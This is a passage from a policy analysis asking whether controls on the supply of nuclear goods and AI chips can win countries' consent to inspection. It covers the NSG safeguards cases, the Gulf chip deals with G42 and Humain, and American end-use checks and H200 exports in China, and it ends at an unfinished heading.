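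Political changes at home better explain the timing. Civilian governments had replaced military ones in Argentina in 1983 and Brazil in 1985, and the two countries were ending their rivalry. South Africa's war in Angola was winding down, and de Klerk's government was preparing to negotiate an end to apartheid. Better access to nuclear trade probably made inspection more attractive to governments that already had reasons to accept it. Its effect is hard to separate from that of the political changes, because the suppliers tightened their conditions in the same few years.

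Trade seems to have been a clearer motive for Argentina's next steps. On 27 April 1992, just after the Warsaw meeting, its president declared a national system of controls on sensitive exports, according to the IAEA's *Information Circulars*. In December Argentina formally accepted the suppliers' guidelines. It wanted to sell nuclear technology as well as buy it, and joining the group would make it a more respectable seller.

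The joint agency is also closer to mutual verification than anything the suppliers required. Argentina and Brazil each gained the right to inspect the other by agreeing to be inspected, not by threatening to withhold nuclear goods.

### India and the fuel for Tarapur

India is a harder case for supply leverage, because it wanted American fuel but refused the American condition for decades. ThePrint reports that the United States had promised to fuel the Tarapur nuclear plant for 30 years, until 1993. After 1978, it could keep that promise only if India accepted full-scope safeguards or the president granted a waiver. *Breach of an agreement*, an Indian editorial in the Girilal Jain Archive, argued that Congress had in effect abrogated the deal by changing its terms.

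India's refusal was not certain from the start. In 1977, its officials questioned American visitors closely about full-scope safeguards and showed more interest than the Americans had expected, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Consulate General in Bombay to the Department of State*. But India came to demand that the superpowers first negotiate a complete ban on nuclear tests, accept full-scope safeguards themselves and move towards disarmament. The superpowers were unwilling to do this in exchange for inspections in India.

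The United States also found its threat awkward to carry out. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that, while Congress was still considering the law, American officials heard that the Gujarat area could face blackouts if they did not license a fuel shipment. In June 1980 President Carter authorized further fuel exports, although India had not accepted the condition. He maintained that the applications fell within the law's grace period and set no precedent, and he judged that withholding the fuel would set back non-proliferation. A supplier that stops deliveries may lose the inspection rights that came with them, so by cutting off Tarapur the United States risked losing its existing limited access.

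That October, the Indian foreign minister told his American counterpart that late shipments had kept Tarapur running below capacity, according to Muskie (1980), in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Muskie to President Carter*. In later talks, an Indian official complained that India received fuel one year at a time, while Japan and West Germany had seven or eight years' supply in stock. He repeated that India could not accept full-scope safeguards, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in India*.

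India could hold out because Tarapur was a small part of its programme. *U.S.-India safeguards dispute* describes India's dependence on American nuclear supplies as "almost negligible". India then found another supplier for the one plant that did depend on the United States, and French fuel arrived in May 1983. The arrangement kept safeguards on Tarapur but did not extend them to the rest of India's programme. India still needed American reactor parts and urgently requested them that summer, according to the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 198* (1983), but it did not change its position.

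Even the access at Tarapur was less secure than it looked. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* warned that Washington could no longer suspend deliveries once the agreement ended in 1993. In India's view, plutonium from fuel delivered in the late 1980s would then be free of all restrictions once it left the site. Inspection rights that depend on a sales contract may end when the contract does, even though the buyer still has the goods.

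The condition should have made it harder for India to find replacements after 1992. But Russia relied on the safety exception when it supplied fuel for Tarapur in 2001, and critics accused it of undermining the condition.

The suppliers changed the condition for India. In July 2005 President George W. Bush promised to seek full civil nuclear cooperation with India, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* reports. On 6 September 2008 the NSG waived its full-scope safeguards requirement for India, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, allowing members to sell to Indian civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards. In return, India had agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities, sign a safeguards agreement for the civilian ones, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and strengthen its export controls.

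India's 2006 separation plan called for 14 of the country's 22 power reactors, including those under construction, to be under safeguards by 2014. Four already were, and two more were Russian-supplied reactors that would have come under safeguards anyway. The plan therefore added eight reactors, which India had built itself. The other eight power reactors, the fast breeder programme and the military facilities remained closed to inspectors.

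This is a significant success for conditional supply, since the prospect of foreign fuel and reactors helped persuade a nuclear-armed state to admit inspectors to plants that no foreign supplier had sold it. But India chose which plants to open, and the suppliers had to give up the full-scope condition to get inspectors into them. The suppliers also had other reasons to agree, because Washington wanted closer relations with India and reactor companies wanted its business. A government that opened its data centres on similar terms could use the ones it kept closed for a forbidden run.

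### Pakistan and its other suppliers

Pakistan got round the controls mainly by buying goods that were not covered. France agreed in the 1970s to sell it a reprocessing plant but backed out under American pressure. By then Pakistan was also working on enrichment. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, had taken centrifuge designs from the European enrichment company URENCO and was buying parts from its suppliers. The programme had working centrifuges by 1978.

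Many of the parts were dual-use goods. Inverters, for instance, control electric motors in lifts and other ordinary machines, but some high-frequency models can also run centrifuges. Stewart found that Britain knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be looking for inverters. Because the suppliers' group had stopped meeting, British officials had to approach other manufacturing countries one by one, starting with the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland. One Department of Trade official accepted British controls on inverters reluctantly, because he worried that they would harm ordinary trade. Stewart thinks the group could have coordinated such controls much sooner if it had kept meeting, even without agreement on full-scope safeguards.

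After 1992, Pakistan could still buy power reactors from China. When China joined the NSG in 2004, it reportedly declared that two reactors at Chashma in Pakistan were part of an existing arrangement and therefore exempt from the 1992 condition. In 2010 it announced two more and claimed the same exemption. Bowen reports that this was controversial, but other members had no formal means of stopping it. Inspectors can visit the Chashma reactors but not Pakistan's weapons facilities. Because China was willing to supply its power reactors, Pakistan had little commercial reason to accept wider inspection.

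### Why stronger inspections are still not a condition

Iraq ran a secret weapons programme even though it had joined the NPT and accepted full-scope safeguards. Inspectors had concentrated on the material and sites that Iraq declared. The IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997 to improve the chances of finding undeclared work. States that adopt it must report more about their nuclear activities and give inspectors wider access, so that inspectors can judge whether a state's declaration is complete as well as correct. An AI treaty would face a similar problem with undeclared chips.

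Many non-proliferation experts wanted the suppliers to require the Additional Protocol, as they had required full-scope safeguards. In 2000, the NSG encouraged countries to adopt it. In 2005 and 2006, the group discussed making it a condition of sale but did not agree. By June 2021, 57 members of the United Nations still did not have an Additional Protocol in force.

The NSG decides by consensus, and Bowen explains why its 48 governments could not agree to make an Additional Protocol a condition of supply. Argentina, Brazil and Belarus were members with nuclear power stations but no Additional Protocol in force. If the group had adopted the condition immediately, they could not have imported fuel or equipment for their own reactors. China's sales to Pakistan would also have been at risk. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, objected that the condition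 would violate their right under the NPT to peaceful nuclear energy.

This differs from 1992, when requiring full-scope safeguards put very little burden on the suppliers because the non-nuclear-weapon states among them already had such safeguards. In 2011, the group did adopt a limited version of the new condition, for exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology. The buyer needs an Additional Protocol or, until it has one, a regional inspection arrangement approved by the IAEA's board. That alternative lets Argentina and Brazil qualify through their joint agency.

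Bowen suggests extending this wording to all Trigger List exports, exempting existing contracts, or giving countries several years to adopt the protocol before the condition takes effect. Each option would make agreement easier but has drawbacks. Exempting existing contracts, for example, could lead to more disputes like the one over Chashma. Bowen argues that suppliers should weigh these drawbacks against another 15 years without progress. NTI's chronology of the group, which runs to 2025, records updates to the control lists but no general requirement for the Additional Protocol.

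### The states that the condition exempts

The 1992 condition applies only to non-nuclear-weapon states, so China and the United States have been able to buy nuclear goods, including reactors, without accepting full-scope safeguards or opening their weapons programmes to inspection. The nuclear powers were careful to protect this position. When Britain prepared for the London talks in 1975, one of its three main aims was to keep the guidelines from affecting its status as a nuclear-weapon state. In 1992 its defence ministry worried that the new dual-use controls might make it harder to buy parts for British weapons.

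The INF Treaty gave Washington and Moscow the same inspection rights, and those inspections had nothing to do with nuclear trade. A chip treaty between Washington and Beijing would resemble it in that each government would want to inspect the other. Most countries that accepted full-scope safeguards had agreed not to have nuclear weapons at all, which made it easier to let inspectors look everywhere. China and the United States, by contrast, would both keep large numbers of AI chips, including some for military work.

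New suppliers are a further difficulty. Strulak describes how countries such as Argentina, Brazil, South Korea and China began to offer nuclear goods in the 1980s. The established suppliers invited them to adopt the guidelines, which worked fairly well with countries that wanted to be accepted as responsible exporters. China's reactors in Pakistan show that membership does not always prevent a sale. With AI chips, China is building the rival supply, and it is also the country whose consent Washington would be seeking in exchange for chips. American officials can ask other chip-producing countries not to sell without the same conditions, but they can hardly expect Chinese companies to withhold chips from China.

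## Chip exports to the UAE and Saudi Arabia on conditions

The United States has also attached conditions to AI chips. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia wanted to become centres of AI computing and needed American chips to do it. To get them, the two countries' leading AI companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia, accepted security and reporting requirements. G42 also broke with its Chinese suppliers. These deals are the best evidence so far that a chip supplier can obtain consent to oversight, though the terms are mostly secret and the United States relaxed some of them within eight months.

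### G42's break with Huawei and its agreement with Microsoft

In November 2023 BIS began to require a licence for advanced AI chips going to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. The US government blocked large sales to the Gulf because it feared that the chips would end up in China, according to WSJ's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026).

G42 gave officials a specific reason to worry because it had used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese technology companies. It removed the equipment, sold shares, and began checking its business partners against the US government's list of restricted parties. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a CSET study of the Gulf deals, describes these steps as the company's own decisions, influenced by geopolitics, that went further than its contracts required. Supply leverage probably affected G42 before anyone wrote a formal condition, since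 a company that needs a licence has good reason to address the licensing office's concerns.

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and a seat on the board, and G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. They also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, a contract between the two companies that both governments helped negotiate. It commits them to obey American export law, raise security standards and prevent anyone from diverting Microsoft's technology. A joint committee of the two companies is meant to review compliance every quarter. In a dispute, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London rather than in the Emirati courts.

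The text is secret, but Microsoft has described some of the safeguards. G42 vets its customers to exclude Chinese ones. Microsoft has also considered a "vault within a vault", which would separate the advanced chips and model weights from the rest of the data centre physically and in software. In September 2024 the US government approved chip exports to a facility in the UAE that Microsoft operates, with limits on access and use.

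Microsoft runs the cloud software inside G42's buildings, so it can presumably see which customers use the chips and how much they use them, which is more than an occasional inspector would learn. But the US government does not automatically receive that information, and Microsoft has invested $1.5 billion in the company it is overseeing. The agreement also seems to cover only the systems that Microsoft operates. G42 could do other work on other machines, and the joint committee would have no authority over it.

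### Announcements, licences and deliveries

When President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, governments and companies announced much larger projects. G42 would build Stargate UAE, a ten-square-mile campus where American companies such as OpenAI would run the AI systems. The first phase would use about 100,000 Nvidia GB300s, which are Blackwell chips. Under a preliminary agreement between the two governments, the UAE could reportedly import up to 500,000 Blackwell chips a year, four-fifths of them for American companies' data centres. Humain, owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced a first order of 18,000 GB300s and a joint investment of more than $5 billion with Amazon's cloud business.

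None of these announcements authorised any exports. Licences took another six months, partly because officials still worried about the UAE's relations with China. Before approving any sales, the Commerce Department also reportedly pressed the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

On 19 November 2025 the U.S. Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* said the approvals were conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that BIS would monitor compliance. It also said BIS was still "engaging with the companies" about the requirements, so the details may not have been final when the department announced the approvals.

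The approved chips would fill a data centre of about 100 megawatts in each country. G42 had earlier sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had spoken of 600,000 over three years. A small first approval gives the buyer a reason to keep to the supplier's conditions, because it could still lose most of its order.

Deliveries were slow. Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, but by July 2026 G42 had received only a "first batch" of unknown size. By then the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, and Iranian drones and missiles had hit data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. Humain nevertheless kept expanding its plans, adding 84 megawatts of Nvidia computing capacity in October 2026, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

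The approvals then grew much larger. On 23 November 2026, the United States agreed to authorize up to 300,000 chips for Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) A Qatari state company may buy up to 100,000, and the rest are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate.

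### The UAE's exemption in July 2026

The UAE no longer needs a licence for many of its purchases. On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the country into a group that includes close American allies. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists who can now receive AI chips without a licence:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies
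- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI

Other companies in the UAE still need a licence, or they can apply to join the list and expect a decision within 30 days. G42 and Core42 will also have to apply if they have not become American companies by the April deadline. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42.

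The rule lists G42 without requiring it to meet a security standard, file reports or admit inspectors. An article in Just Security concludes that G42 can now buy chips without the security conditions on its earlier shipments, and that the United States gave up control over computing power for little in return. The criticism is fair, but the article makes the exemption sound broader than it is. G42's approval expires after nine months unless BIS renews it, and separate restrictions on particular uses and users still apply.

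Those restrictions became more important in November 2026, when BIS added its control on remote access, which also covers G42's data centres. Just Security had warned in July that the exemption removed the limits on Chinese remote access to Emirati data centres. The BIS control limits that access again, but it is a worldwide American rule that would apply even if G42 had promised nothing.

BIS justified the exemption mainly by citing the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its help in the war with Iran, its investments in the American economy and its own export controls. BIS did not report how well G42 had complied with the November 2025 conditions. If G42 had to meet those conditions before it could buy chips freely, whether it did so has not been made public.

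### What the buyers accepted, and who checks

The US government normally keeps export licences confidential. In November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a special legal power to publish approvals for Chinese buyers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The conditions in the Gulf licences remain secret, so outsiders must infer them from official statements, press reports and company disclosures.

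| What the buyer accepted | What is public | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Security at the site and for remote users | The Commerce Department confirms that there are requirements, but has not published the standards | BIS; also the joint committee for systems under the Microsoft–G42 agreement |
| Reports to the US government | The Commerce Department confirms the duty for G42 and Humain, but not what they report or how often | BIS |
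| Limits on Chinese customers | Microsoft has described G42's customer vetting; the Commerce Department says the regional deals include "Know Your Customer" requirements | The companies first, then BIS |
| Limits on resale and diversion | American law restricts both re-export and transfers within the country; G42 has also made a commitment to Microsoft | BIS, and Microsoft for its own technology |
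| Activity logs, audits and American inspections | Chavez reported in October 2025 that the licences were expected to require them; the government has not confirmed this | Unknown |

The last row matters most for verification and is the least certain. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE, who works with the Emirati authorities to monitor sensitive goods. Such officers can visit a buyer to confirm that a shipment is where it should be, but they work in the country with its government's permission. The United States therefore still needed consent, even from a partner it supplied with chips.

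A visiting officer could check for diversion quite well by inspecting a random sample of chips, but would not learn what the chips had computed. Even if a GB300 were no faster than an H100, 35,000 of them could perform 10^24 operations, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 20 hours.

The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank that favours the sales, called the security and reporting requirements a "vague mandate" in January 2026 and asked the Commerce Department to publish them. Its main concern was that chipmakers and data-centre operators need clear rules before they invest. Publication would also help anyone judging the deals as a model for verification, since "rigorous" requirements could mean filing a yearly sales form or admitting inspectors without notice.

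### The inspection programme that no Gulf company joined

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already designed a more standard bargain, the Data Center Validated End-User programme. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created the programme, which took effect in October 2024. The programme extended an older scheme that lets American exporters ship certain goods to a foreign company without separate licences once BIS has approved that company.

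Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that a data-centre operator might have to give BIS detailed information about its customers, security and compliance procedures to win approval. The host government also had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe and secure. Operators had to accept on-site reviews by American officials, along with audits and reporting.

This programme resembled the way nuclear suppliers work more closely than any other American arrangement for selling AI chips. The operator and its government would both have agreed to oversight before the chips arrived, and every applicant would have faced the same process. On-site reviewers could have checked the chips in the building against the sales records, and the customers against the operator's own files. But Chavez points out that even this programme would not necessarily have shown the US government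 clearly how operators divided their computing power or trained models.

By October 2025 no Gulf company appeared to have joined. Chavez suggests that the requirements may have been too strict, or that the governments preferred to negotiate special terms for strategic projects. Both explanations are plausible, and they are compatible. G42 and Humain had little reason to volunteer for a standard inspection programme once they could obtain chips through separately negotiated licences. The US government thus undercut its own programme, whereas suppliers in the nuclear trade had feared that competitors would win sales by asking for less inspection.

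In January 2025, BIS revised its data-centre programme as part of the AI Diffusion Rule and delayed some basic security duties until January 2026, according to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' articles. Holland & Knight reports that the programme ended with the Diffusion Rule in November 2026. The American government thus dropped its most developed system for reviewing foreign data centres on site while tightening its control over Chinese customers.

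### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Under the Malaysian plan that The Vanguard USA reported, data centres would disclose their chip imports and power use to their own government, which could check one figure against the other. If a data centre has declared 20,000 H100s, which need about 25 megawatts, but uses 60 megawatts, it may have undeclared chips. If it uses only 5 megawatts, the chips may be idle or somewhere else. Neither figure would show what the chips were computing.

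A national disclosure rule could also cover more chips than the Gulf licences do. An American licence covers only chips that fall under American law, but Malaysia can ask every data centre on its territory about every imported chip, including Chinese ones. In that respect the plan resembles the national declaration that an AI treaty would need, or the first step in full-scope safeguards. Someone would still have to check the declarations, and it is unclear whether Malaysia would inspect the sites or share the figures with other governments.

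American pressure may have influenced Malaysia's disclosure plan. The minister seems to have spoken shortly before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that exporters would need a licence to send AI chips to Malaysia. In BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Department also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status under American export controls. Malaysia therefore had good reason to show that it knew where its chips were. But it also has its own uses for the information, such as planning its electricity supply, so the plan is weaker evidence of supply leverage than G42's break with Huawei.

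### Whether the deals are a prototype

Chavez argues that the Gulf partnerships could become prototypes for later American AI deals. The Gulf states provide land and money, American companies supply the technology and often run it, and the two sides can build security and accountability into the data centres from the start. The Middle East Institute also expects the approvals to be a model for other Gulf states, East Africa and South Asia. The Qatar deal gives these views some support, since the U.S. Department of Commerce says the deal's requirements on physical access, remote access and customer checks are like those in earlier deals in the region.

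This is a promising model for export deals. But Chavez himself warns that without effective oversight, the projects could end up American in name only. He would make the system more consistent, with published criteria for access and stricter monitoring where the host country's institutions are weak. Buyers have so far been willing to accept conditions, but it is unclear whether the conditions work, because neither BIS nor the companies appear to have published the results of any checks.

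The deals are a much weaker model for mutual verification, because BIS monitors G42 and Humain but no Emirati or Saudi official has a right to examine an American data centre. The Gulf states probably tolerated this imbalance because neither was trying to confirm that the United States was keeping to a limit of its own.

G42's separation from Huawei also made the American conditions more effective than they would be elsewhere. If a company uses only American-controlled chips, oversight of the chips it was sold covers all the chips it has. Exclusivity can therefore partly substitute for full-scope safeguards, but only until the buyer has a second source of chips, which a country with its own chip industry always has.

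The Gulf buyers had no equally good alternative. Chinese companies such as Huawei and Alibaba offer AI infrastructure abroad, but G42 and Humain wanted Nvidia's best chips and the American software and cloud services that go with them. Chavez thinks the American advantage may be temporary, since China is improving its chips and expanding its cloud business. The UAE also relies on the United States for military cooperation, and Just Security reports speculation that Gulf states invested in American AI partly to secure American protection. It is therefore hard to say how much of their consent was due to the chips alone.

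The United States also wanted the sales, so it could not easily threaten to withhold the chips. The Commerce Department promoted the 2025 approvals as a way to extend American dominance in AI, and the UAE has over $1 trillion invested in the United States. Chavez warns that this money may reverse the leverage, because American companies that depend on Gulf funding could begin to favour Gulf priorities.

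An approval is poor evidence that the buyer met demanding conditions when the supplier's officials may have other reasons to approve the sale. Before the November 2025 approvals, the UAE's national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. Just Security suggests that these ties may also have helped the UAE win its exemption in July 2026. The ties do not prove that anyone traded chips for money.

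The supplier's influence is strongest before delivery. An operator might receive 100,000 licensed chips and then add a few thousand more, along with extra cooling and another building. Chavez calls this "drift". Each change seems minor and appears to comply with the rules, but the finished site may be one that American officials never evaluated. If they then object, they can revoke licences and stop future shipments, but the chips already in the building would keep working under the host country's physical control.

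## Whether chip supply can buy China's consent to inspection

The Gulf states accepted American conditions partly because they could not make AI chips themselves. China makes some of its own, and in a treaty it would be Washington's main rival, so it has less reason to accept. But American officials have visited Chinese companies for decades to check what they did with American goods. When Beijing stopped arranging these visits, Washington got it to resume them by threatening the companies' supplies. This is the best evidence that control of supply can get China to consent to some kind of inspection.

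### American end-use checks in China

In an end-use check, an official of the exporting government visits a buyer to confirm that a product is where it should be and that the buyer is using it as the licence requires. The Commerce Department announced its hundredth check in China around 2000, and one of its officials said that it had taken more than 15 years to reach the agreement with Beijing that allowed them. Most of the checks were on high-performance computers, the kind of product that Beijing had refused to let Western governments inspect in the mid-1970s.

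In April 2004 the two governments exchanged letters on how to conduct the visits. That October Kenneth Juster, the American official in charge, said his teams were keeping to the schedule without "any resistance" and had found no diversions (USINFO 2004).

Washington then came closer to trading supply for inspection. From 2007 it let selected Chinese companies into the Validated End-User programme, which it later extended to foreign data centres. Three of the Chinese companies could buy chipmaking equipment without a licence for each shipment. In return, companies in the programme had to agree to reviews of their records and on-site reviews by American officials. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008), an audit for Congress, reports that the Chinese government had not agreed to these reviews by September 2008. The Commerce Department was relying on the 2004 understanding, which is classified, as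 a stopgap. GAO recommended suspending the programme in China until Beijing agreed to the reviews. The department refused, arguing that the 2004 understanding covered every export-control inspection in China.

A Chinese company's consent was therefore not enough, because its government also had to agree. The reward was also modest, since only one of the three companies had received any chipmaking equipment through the programme by June 2008.

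American inspectors also have less freedom in China than elsewhere. A check there needs Chinese approval and must take place within 180 days of shipment, while in other countries officers can often return for up to five years, according to *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for “Win-At-All-Costs” Approach*, the law firm Kelley Drye's summary of a December 2023 congressional report. A buyer in China could therefore wait six months and then divert a machine without facing a check.

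### The threat that restarted the visits

By 2022 end-use checks in China had stopped. Matthew Axelrod, then BIS's head of enforcement, told a Senate committee that the Chinese government had not scheduled one in more than two years, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023).

On 7 October 2022, BIS set deadlines for host governments to arrange checks on companies. If a government did not arrange a check within 60 days of a request, BIS could add the company to its Unverified List, which names buyers whose reliability BIS has been unable to confirm. Exporters cannot use licence exceptions to supply a listed company, and must get a signed statement from it even for goods that need no licence. After another 60 days without a check, BIS would start moving the company to the much more restrictive Entity List.

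China soon began scheduling checks again, and Axelrod counted more than 90 in seven months. On 16 December 2022, 26 Chinese companies and institutions left the Unverified List, according to BIS's *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List* (2023). The original announcement, BIS's *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022), gives a net figure of 25 across all its restricted lists. Another 27 left on 22 August 2023, and four more followed on 15 December, including a state-owned heavy machinery maker, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Removes 4 Chinese Companies From Unverified List* (2023).

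BIS credits the new policy, though it has an interest in doing so. Some visits might have resumed anyway, because the two years without checks overlapped with China's strict pandemic controls, which the government began to lift in December 2022. But the timing favours BIS's explanation. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022) reports that Alan Estevez, who then ran the bureau, was already calling the Chinese Commerce Ministry "more forthcoming" on 6 December. The companies that left the list ten days later had presumably passed most of their checks while the controls were still in place. Estevez also warned that he had seen such changes of attitude before and that they might not last.

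The same threat failed with Russia. In December 2022, BIS moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Moscow still would not allow checks. Russia was at war in Ukraine and had already lost much of its trade with the United States, so its companies had far less to lose than Chinese companies. Even with China, BIS only partly succeeded. It added 13 more Chinese names to the Unverified List on 19 December 2023, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 13 Chinese Entities to Unverified List* (2023). Beijing may not have been to blame for all of them, because BIS also lists companies that it cannot find or that cannot show it the goods.

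The visits were limited in scope. *Revisions to the Unverified List* (Federal Register, 2023) names the 27 entities that left the list that August, including Hunan University, several makers of lasers and optics, and a food-control centre in Dandong. None was a leading AI developer. During a check, the buyer must show the inspector the American item or documents that account for it. The inspector has no right to examine a Chinese-made machine beside it or to learn everything a computer has calculated.

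The 90 checks also amount to only about three a week across all of China and every kind of controlled product. No Chinese official visited an American company in return.

This episode is therefore good evidence that Beijing will accept a small intrusion to protect valuable trade. It is weaker evidence about AI chips, because the companies were protecting their access to American-controlled goods in general. Washington already refuses to sell China its best AI chips, so it would have to offer them rather than threaten to take them away.

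### The H20 and the fear of back doors

China's reaction to the chips Washington has offered is discouraging. In July 2025, the Trump administration reversed a restriction on the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Within weeks, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor security risks" in the chip, as CSIS recounts. The regulators cited claims, originally from American experts, that the chips could track users' location or be disabled remotely. Nvidia strongly denied that the chips had any back doors.

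It is unclear how seriously Beijing took the accusation. If it believed that the chips might contain hidden functions, the features that make American chips easier to monitor would also make them harder to sell in China. A treaty could try to solve this with devices that both governments design and examine, but an American export rule gives China no such role. Or Beijing may have wanted an excuse to protect its own chipmakers, in which case even perfect proof that the H20 was safe would not have helped much.

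CSIS expects Beijing to present even limited tracking requirements as American overreach and a reason to develop Chinese alternatives. The Institute for Security and Technology argues more generally that each added layer of monitoring may shorten the period in which China depends on American chips. The supplier would then reduce its influence by using it. This seems plausible for China, which was trying to replace American chips anyway.

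Chinese officials have also discouraged purchases directly. According to the institute, they reportedly warned companies not to buy foreign chips unless strictly necessary, and in some cases approved imports only if the buyer also bought a minimum number of Chinese chips, in a reported ratio of 70:30.

### Who is holding back the H200

The H200 is a better test because it is a much more powerful chip. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reports that it is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, and that Chinese companies had already expressed interest in it when President Trump agreed in December 2025 to allow sales. Chinese officials held emergency meetings that month to decide whether to let it in.

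Under the terms BIS set out in January 2026, total shipments to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers for domestic use. Each chip must pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, which also allows Washington to charge a 25 per cent tariff on it. The terms also require disclosure of the buyer's remote users and restrict resale. These conditions are much lighter than letting foreign inspectors into a data centre, but few of the chips have reached the Chinese mainland.

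American permission was not the main obstacle to H200 exports to China. By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). But two months later, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress there had been only "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

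In August, ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries of H200 chips under import licences that Beijing was granting case by case. Each company reportedly had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to people who spoke to Reuters for CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders from the Chinese" as they tried to build their own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent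 says*. His remark would be misleading if taken to mean that Chinese companies do not want H200s.

Prices on the unofficial market also suggest strong demand. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. CNA adds that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia card that complies with the export rules, with a combined list price above $35 billion.

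By then Nvidia had also stopped supplying the H200. It reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of H200-generation chips to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, but told investors on 17 November that it was no longer shipping them. It did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

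The dispute matters for verification because Chinese companies and the Chinese government appear to want different things. A company short of computing power might well let an American auditor into its data centre in exchange for 100,000 H200s. But the Chinese government would also have to admit the auditor, and it is keeping many of the chips out, whereas the UAE's government wanted G42 to get them.

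Beijing has not refused the H200 altogether, though. In July, the technology publication The Information reported that officials would allow limited purchases for training models, possibly fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and wanted companies to use Chinese chips to run the finished models. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks China may treat the H200 as a stopgap until its own factories can produce enough chips. It also thinks Beijing may be holding back imports to improve its position in wider negotiations. If so, Beijing might still respond to a better offer. Washington has not publicly offered its most advanced chips in exchange for inspections, so nobody knows whether Beijing would accept.

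### How many chips China can make

China depends on American chips. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology cited an estimate that the new policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories would make in 2026. That ratio is a forecast, and it depends heavily on which Chinese chips count as comparable.

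Chip quality is harder to quantify. The institute reports that the H200 generally has better software than Huawei's Ascend chips, connects more effectively in large clusters and does more work for the same electricity. The gap narrows when engineers carefully fit Chinese hardware and software together. In November 2026, CNA still described the H200 as having capabilities Chinese chips could not match, even though Nvidia had moved on to newer generations. Bessent said China was "probably many years behind", but he was defending the administration's policy and gave no figures.

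In 2008, GAO estimated that Chinese chip factories were only one or two years behind American ones. At the time, they could still buy much of their advanced equipment from the United States, Europe and Japan. The gap seems to have grown since then, probably in part because of export controls.

But a country can be short of chips for its economy and still have plenty for a secret training run. If Chinese factories made 400,000 chips in a year, each about as fast as an H200, which has the same peak speed as an H100, they could supply more than 500 clusters of 750 chips. Each cluster could exceed the limit in MIRI's draft treaty in 39 days. If the chips were half as fast, they would still be enough for more than 250 clusters of equal power.

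Inspection therefore has to cover Chinese chips from the beginning, even if China has not caught up. As China makes more chips, the bargain gets harder because China needs American chips less and inspectors have more Chinese chips to check. An offer of American chips would probably be worth more to Beijing now than in five years, but even now it would have to be valuable enough for Beijing to let inspectors into factories and data centres that contain nothing American.

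### Rare earths, gallium and the suspended ban

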